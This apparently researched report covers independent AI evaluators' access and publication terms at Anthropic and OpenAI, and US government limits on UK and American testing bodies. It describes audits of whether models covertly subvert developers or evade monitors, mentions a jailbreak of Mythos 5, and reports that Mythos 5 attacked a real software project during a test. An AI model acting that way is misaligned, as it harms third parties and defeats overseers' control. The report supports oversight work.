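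The only document behind the Reuters story is a contract the agency had seen. Its consent clause for confidential information is much like the one in OpenAI's published terms. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts, but here the confidential material may be the evidence that a model is dangerous. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

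### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also dismissed three employees that autumn. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

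The dismissals and the stated reason for them are established, but the motive is not. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. An employee who passes internal information to an evaluator could well breach a policy on sensitive information, so OpenAI would call a breach what the employee would call cooperation. Settling the matter would require reading the messages alongside the rules in force when the employees sent them.

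All three were safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi. He worries that the dismissals will discourage other staff from talking to outsiders. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with his former employer. Still, the dismissals probably made some staff more careful, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Embedded evaluators depend on staff to volunteer information that isn't in any document, and they can lose that source even if the developer leaves their own access unchanged.

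Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why anyone was having these conversations when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and he said nobody had a good answer.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

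Customer data, legally privileged information, and model architecture are off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The team works under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

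The exclusions matter more for some questions than for others. An evaluator who wants to know whether Anthropic monitors its internal agents can mostly do without customer data. Legal privilege could be a bigger obstacle, because lawyers tend to get involved as soon as an incident is serious. Evaluators might need information about the architecture to judge whether a future model's written reasoning can be trusted. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking outside the text, monitors that read the text would catch less, and METR would need Anthropic's permission to learn whether the design had changed in this way.

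METR's publication terms at Anthropic are better than those it had at OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

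The effect of the categories depends on how narrowly they are applied. A report that METR published on 5 November gives some indication, although the work behind it was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding was published even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

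"We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is legitimate, but outsiders can't assess it without seeing the redacted text. Anthropic left in an unflattering conclusion but removed much of the evidence for it, so readers have to rely on METR's word, though that is much better than relying on Anthropic's.

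METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Reuters reports that Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third have employee-like access and much the same publication rights as those in the second.

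SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A trial period is sensible because an inexperienced evaluator may leak secrets or misread what it finds, but it also gives an evaluator hoping for a better tier an especially strong reason to avoid annoying the company that decides. SecureBio's policy is to keep unfavourable results in its reports, but its contract requires Anthropic's approval, and it would only become clear whether the policy can survive that requirement if Anthropic withheld approval.

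### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would run model evaluations and adversarial tests and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

Anthropic pays for this work directly. According to CNBC, it said it does so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this partnership alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial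 business with the companies they assess.

According to Clubic, Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, real independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. It defines independence as having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Unlike a ten-person start-up, Accenture can presumably afford to lose the fee for one safety assessment. But it might be less willing to lose the rest of its business with Anthropic, which is much the same conflict that Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

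There is no sign that Faculty has softened a finding. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". A client relationship makes that trust harder to earn, even for an honest firm.

Nonprofits can avoid the conflict if donors pay. Anthropic said that METR and other nonprofits it was talking to planned to use their own funding for pilots. METR can now afford to do this. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and that dependence is probably harder to remove than a financial one.

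### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. It promised assessors "deep access". Depending on the needs of each evaluation, they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the work as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

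Each assessor has its own subject. Apollo's is whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Six Apollo researchers will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring subversion out.
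- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. OpenAI says Apollo can use resources including checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours in the first stage. Apollo can also query intermediate versions of models and see the results of training runs, along with rewards and any reasoning traces, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

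METR is assessing misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

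Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both sides intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This considerably restricts the programme, because its first phase is largely about models in training and internal use.

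Goodfire is harder to count as an evaluator. It will analyse the insides of models during training to help with debugging and alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If that is right, Goodfire showed some independence by refusing, but it would also be assessing a company that might bid again.

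Apollo published the most about its terms, which makes those terms the best guide to how an embedded assessment at OpenAI works. Access covers agreed claims, specific models and agreed periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations go on record, and Apollo's team works on OpenAI's equipment. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

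Apollo writes its own conclusions for publication. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The unusual term is that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this rule, since employees misremember and exaggerate, and a careful evaluator would want to confirm a remark before publishing it anyway. But suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and OpenAI withheld the logs and declined to attest to the claim. Apollo could neither check the claim nor publish it. It could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something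 and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers what the engineer had said.

All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's commitment, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Their view should be discounted somewhat because they have a dispute with the company, but people without one came to similar conclusions. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow, though he described the four projects as reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily and thought it had chosen good partners. He also pointed out that the evaluators get no access to Slack, where staff discuss their daily work, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments,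 which was the first task on Amodei's list.

OpenAI's pilots are not the employee-like access Altman promised, but there are good arguments for running them. A team that spends four months on one defined question, with the relevant data, may answer it better than six people with broad access to a company of thousands. OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different skills, while Anthropic has given its top tier of access to only one. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

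### The terms side by side

The second column of the table gives the standard, which is employee-level access with the publication rights that Amodei attached to it in September.

| Term | September pledge | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | No end date reported | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
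| Questions | Safety practices and commitments, incidents, alignment of models and training | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate agreed subject for each assessor; none on whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments |
| Systems | Comparable to those open to internal risk teams | Roughly equivalent to those open to internal risk teams | "Some" internal resources, according to the needs of each assessment |
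| Off limits | What a risk team's own staff could not see | Customer data, privileged information, and architecture unless Anthropic approves | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Choice of staff to talk to | Evaluators approach employees directly | Employees may share as they would with a colleague | Apollo: OpenAI selects, Apollo may suggest names |
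| Right to publish | No editorial control by the company | No veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Sensitive information, never a finding merely for being unfavourable | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute redactions publicly | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely for being unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
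| Remarks by employees | No special condition reported | No special condition reported | Apollo: OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |

METR's terms at Anthropic are closer to the pledge than Apollo's at OpenAI on nearly every point. But Anthropic may look more open partly because fewer of its conditions are public. Apollo listed its restrictions at OpenAI one by one, while most of what is public about METR's terms comes from Anthropic's own announcement. METR's first report from inside Anthropic should allow a better comparison, since METR says the report will describe the limits on its work.

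OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on publication than the September promises and the October talks might suggest. Both accept that they may not remove a finding just because it is unflattering, and both let the evaluator say something about redactions. They differ more in what they let the evaluator see.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised, and proposed that the law should require them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was giving evaluators the full employee-like access it had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide and finds openness expensive and annoying. This seems a fairer explanation than bad faith, at least for Anthropic, since excluding model architecture from evaluators' access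 is consistent with protecting intellectual property.

### Apollo and OpenAI argue over scope

The arrangement at OpenAI ran into trouble within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had committed to. He said OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of training a single model. According to Infobae, outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act on their creators' goals.

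Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He added that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the talks were still open. Chen said evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and can contact staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He confirmed that he meant the reinforcement learning run with the most computing power OpenAI had ever used. This is apparently the run OpenAI had assigned to METR in November.

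The two descriptions don't contradict each other. A reinforcement learning run, however large, is one part of the training of one model. Meinke and Chen disagree about whether it is enough, and that depends on which of Apollo's four claims is being checked. With the run's rewards and transcripts, Apollo could say quite a lot about whether this stage of training encouraged subversion in this model, but much less about earlier stages or other models. Checking the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use requires records of what they did when OpenAI's staff used them, which a training run doesn't contain. Chen mentions monitors and transcripts but doesn't say whether they cover internal use.

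OpenAI's best defence is probably that the limit was "initial". Apollo's assessment has two stages, and its first report is about training incentives, so it would make sense to start with the largest training run if the rest followed. But Meinke described a limit on the whole assessment, not just its opening weeks. Either Meinke's account or OpenAI's is wrong about what OpenAI had decided, or OpenAI had not yet decided.

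Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, sided with Apollo in a memo. It thought Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little to check what it was supposed to check. It predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Eight days before the agreements, Apollo Research had published a post on the "persistent, deep access" that embedded evaluators need to verify four claims about scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims). By that standard, a four-month assessment of agreed models was already a compromise, and a single run would fall even further short.

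Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. The episode is therefore hard to call a removal, even if the term includes narrowing an evaluator's scope. OpenAI may be complying with its contract, which limits access to agreed claims, models and periods, and still be falling well short of what Altman promised in September. Outsiders would learn more from a single documented request and OpenAI's answer than they did from the whole exchange.

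Apollo's terms did not stop its head of research from publicly criticising the scope during the work, which evaluators under older contracts might not have risked. Chen's annoyance suggests that speaking out still had a downside. The other three assessors either declined to comment or did not respond to TechCrunch, though Transluce had said when it started that its own assessment was not comparable to employee-level access. Talks over Apollo's scope were continuing, and nobody had set a date for its final report.

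## Governments that kept evaluators out or cut them back

In the autumn of 2026, most of the limits on METR's and Apollo's work came from the companies that had invited them in, but governments can set limits too. During 2026 the US government took a growing part in deciding who could use the most capable American models, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost early access to at least one of them. The US government also stopped its own testing centre from publishing its findings.

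### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations only

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences and offers it only to approved users through "trusted access programs". Anthropic developed one of these programmes, for life scientists, with the US government. It wrote in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

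According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations before Mythos 5.1. That is doubtful, since Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without a pre-release test by the institute. But by 2026 these tests had become routine. The institute tested the first Mythos model in April, and the UK government wrote in an open letter to business leaders that month that the model was substantially more capable of attacking computer systems than any other the institute had assessed. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, before their launch, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

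Press accounts differ on who had access instead. Jones writes of "US vetting organisations", which suggests testers, and ITPro writes that Anthropic gave access to American organisations similar to UK AISI. But Minval, an Azerbaijani news site whose Russian text appears to be a translation of the original Financial Times story, describes American organisations that had passed vetting. Minval's description fits Anthropic's wording better. A company that uses Mythos 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in its own network is a user and may never examine whether the model is dangerous. None of the three accounts names an American body that tested the model before release.

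UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee of the House of Commons. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which suggests that Anthropic had not singled out the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left a request to meet the committee unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away.

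De Zoete also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and wrote that its relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a fair answer if testing is meant to warn the British government about what AI in general can now do, but it is weaker if the aim is to find faults in a particular product, because a test of Astra doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards on Mythos 5.1 work.

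Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out. Minval reports that some British officials suspected the US government had asked Anthropic to do so, but that nobody had confirmed this. A source in the British government said national security officials feared the institute would lose access to the most advanced models.

### The request to let American testers go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the story. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US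 review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company would comment and that the White House did not reply to either outlet.

An official on each side of the Atlantic acknowledged the request, so there is good evidence that it was made. The details are much less certain, because the public accounts don't include its text, when the White House made it, or how long the companies were supposed to wait.

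The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official added that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If "every" is accurate, the policy covered Mythos 5.1, which makes the suspicion in London more plausible. But it would also have covered GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1 and which UK AISI tested before release. Either American testers had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that Washington's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

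ITPro connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story appeared. Once a developer sells a model to the public, UK AISI can presumably use it as any customer can. The request could still prevent the institute from finding faults before launch and from getting access that customers don't have, such as to a version without safeguards.

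Giving one tester priority is milder than excluding another, as long as the second still has time to test before release. If American testers need a week and the launch is a month away, UK AISI loses little. But if they need until launch day, UK AISI gets no pre-release test, even though nobody has refused it one. A request with no public deadline allows either outcome. It also gives a developer that already wanted to refuse UK AISI an easy excuse.

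The British government responded cautiously, saying that UK AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, officials played down the likely impact. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations pitching the institute for a leading role in AI safety and regulation. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Britain had little leverage because the institute's access had always been voluntary, and a protest might have led to further restrictions.

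### The June export restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to take such a request seriously. In June 2026 the US government had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Minval, the controls barred foreign nationals, including employees of American AI companies, from using the models. One member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users, including Americans. ITPro reports that the company considered the flaw only a potential, narrow jailbreak.

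Officials lifted the controls at the end of the month, but access did not fully return. According to Anthropic's 30 June update, cited in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Fable 5 could go on wider release, but Mythos 5 returned only for a limited group of approved US organisations. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute. The episode therefore gave the US government earlier access and left foreign organisations with less than they had before.

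This suggests another possible explanation for what happened to UK AISI in September. Anthropic may have released Mythos 5.1 on the terms under which it had been allowed to restore Mythos 5, without any separate request from Washington about the British. But UK AISI was apparently still working with Mythos 5 in July, when the model attacked a real software project during a test, so the restriction to American organisations had not kept the institute out then. Something probably changed between July and September, perhaps because Washington made a request or Anthropic became more cautious.

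According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the cyber director's office and the White House science office also asked OpenAI in June to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios, citing one source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the day after Axios' report. A limit on customers therefore doesn't have to shut out evaluators, as long as they are exempted.

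By July the government's role had apparently become more routine. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That may well be true legally, but a company that had lost two products for several weeks in June would probably not feel very free to decline.

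### What Britain got back in October

UK AISI's situation improved within weeks. LBC, citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan then announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

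The headlines overstate what the announcement establishes. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, while the September request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so his statement doesn't show whether Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so it is hard to say exactly what they had recovered. Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

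On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published the results of a joint review of the July incident, according to Kumari. They were evidently still cooperating, even on something that embarrassed them both. But the review was about Mythos 5, which the institute already had, so it doesn't show whether the institute had access to Mythos 5.1 either.

Most likely, the US government relaxed or dropped its request and UK AISI regained early access to at least some American models. The October announcements would not prevent Washington from making the same request again. In August, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval, the British Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if ordinary users in Britain, including companies, lost access to the newest models.

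### Private evaluators outside the United States

The UK government can lobby for UK AISI, but a private evaluator in London or Berlin has no comparable advocate. The June and September restrictions would have affected such an evaluator in different ways.

The June controls were based on a person's nationality. Read literally, they would have stopped a French researcher at an American nonprofit from testing Mythos 5, but not an American colleague in the same job. In practice the distinction mattered less, because Anthropic suspended the models for everyone. Evaluation groups are small and recruit internationally, so a longer nationality-based ban could have removed a large part of a team without anyone deciding to exclude the organisation.

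Access to Mythos 5.1 depended on an organisation's location. If de Zoete was right that no organisation outside the United States had the model, private evaluators abroad were shut out along with his institute. He was writing about the institute, though, and gave no example of a private group that had asked and been refused. The White House's request in September was even narrower. As reported, it named UK AISI and did not mention private evaluators.

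The European Commission also objected to the June controls, according to Minval, saying that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. A rule could meet both concerns by letting vetted evaluators in allied countries test a model under the same security conditions as American evaluators. Anthropic has said it aims to extend Mythos 5.1 to international partners, which would be a step toward this, but it gave no date.

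### The United States' own testers

The public would lose less under the US-first policy if American testers had ample resources and published their results. After a series of changes that began in January 2025, the testers lacked ample resources and were not publishing their results by the time of the September request.

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Three days later, Trump issued his own order describing such policies as barriers to American innovation. The revocation ended the government's legal claim to see the test results. Independent evaluators lost no right of access, because Biden's order had never required developers to let them test models.

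Voluntary testing continued under the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November. The institute was still taking on work in February 2025, when it made an agreement with Scale AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that regulation had been used under the guise of national security. But CAISI kept the job of testing models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

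On paper, CAISI's reach grew. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements with all five developers are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the British. The order set up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government a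 model up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The directive came amid reasonable fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help them. But this is a better reason to redact some details than to publish nothing. UK AISI had published findings on Mythos in April that defenders could use. A pause of a few weeks might also make sense while officials agree on new rules, but Congress had started asking about the lack of publications in August, and the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing in November.

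CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The administration fired the first within days of hiring him in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reports departures but doesn't say how many staff remained.

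Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, and both could happen. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the former officials' allegation remains unconfirmed.

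The loss of public reports probably matters more than the changes of name and director. The September request would have made a tester that publishes its results wait behind a government whose main testing centre had stopped publishing. Even if the American tests were excellent, readers outside the government would have learned nothing from them and would have waited longer for results from London. Semafor noted similar concerns that month about how little the administration had disclosed of its AI security framework.

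In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to check, independently of the services that buy weapons, whether those weapons work in realistic conditions. Its work now extends to systems that use AI. Hegseth said that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. Any large testing bureaucracy is likely to duplicate some work, but an independent office is partly meant to, since it checks work the services have already done. The cut weakened scrutiny of military AI but had no direct effect on the release of commercial models, which the office does not review.

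### Whether any model went untested

Outside evaluators did some testing on most of the models involved in these events. UK AISI examined Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before Anthropic launched them and before the export controls took effect. One peer said in the House of Lords that UK AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released them anyway, so the problem in this case was what happened after the test. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the month of the White House's request. It is less clear whether anyone outside OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, because the reports about the request don't mention such a test.

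When a government shrinks a testing body instead of excluding it, no single model goes conspicuously untested, but the body has less time and expertise for each model it handles. The damage is therefore hard to see in any one release, and a developer can still truthfully say that the government tested its product.

Mythos 5.1 is the model most likely to have had no outside test before release, but this is unproven. If the White House did review every new frontier model, American officials tested it, and that would count as an outside evaluation. METR or another American group may also have examined it under a confidential agreement. A secret test is of little use to people outside those agreements. They have Anthropic's own account of the model but cannot compare it with findings from the institute that had tested its predecessors.

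## The reasons given, tested against the evidence

Anthropic never explained UK AISI's absence from the testing of Mythos 5.1, but developers and officials have given reasons for removing evaluators in other cases. They cite the risk of leaked trade secrets, possible damage from the tests, the national security implications of a dangerous model, the time testing takes, and doubts about the value of the results. Each concern has some basis. But it justifies removing an evaluator only if outsiders make the problem worse than the developer's own staff already do and no lesser restriction would deal with it.

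### Trade secrets

A developer's lead over its rivals consists largely of knowledge that researchers can carry in memory, such as which training methods worked and which failed at great expense. An evaluator who spends months inside the company will learn some of it and still know it after leaving. The fear that evaluators would take such knowledge to a rival came up throughout the autumn's talks on editorial control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The fear is more reasonable because the same few groups work for competing developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

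METR guards against leaks with a set of confidentiality rules, and it has published the version in force in February 2026. The rules sort information into six levels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know which model it is and who developed it, and even among themselves they use an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Nobody else at METR can see the model's answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room display, a bet on a prediction market, or a denial that METR has access to a particular model, which can hint by elimination at the models it does have. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security attestation that covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date but not how well they work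 over time.

These rules mostly guard against carelessness and break-ins. They would do less to stop an evaluator from taking what they know to a rival developer. But developers already run that risk with their own researchers, who know far more than an evaluator does.

There seems to be no public record of an outside evaluator leaking a developer's secrets. The closest cases are two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a lot of METR's credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and invested more in security. The lack of known leaks is only moderately reassuring, because a leak through conversation would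 be hard to detect and neither side would be eager to announce one. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and METR's exposed endpoint is a good argument for that condition.

How much an evaluator could leak also depends on the kind of access it has. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The two are direct competitors, and they could presumably do this because a model's answers reveal little about how its developer built it. Testing an unreleased model also reveals how good it is, but that stops being a secret at launch. Trade secrets are therefore a poor reason to refuse an ordinary pre-release test, but a much better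 reason to limit who may read training records.

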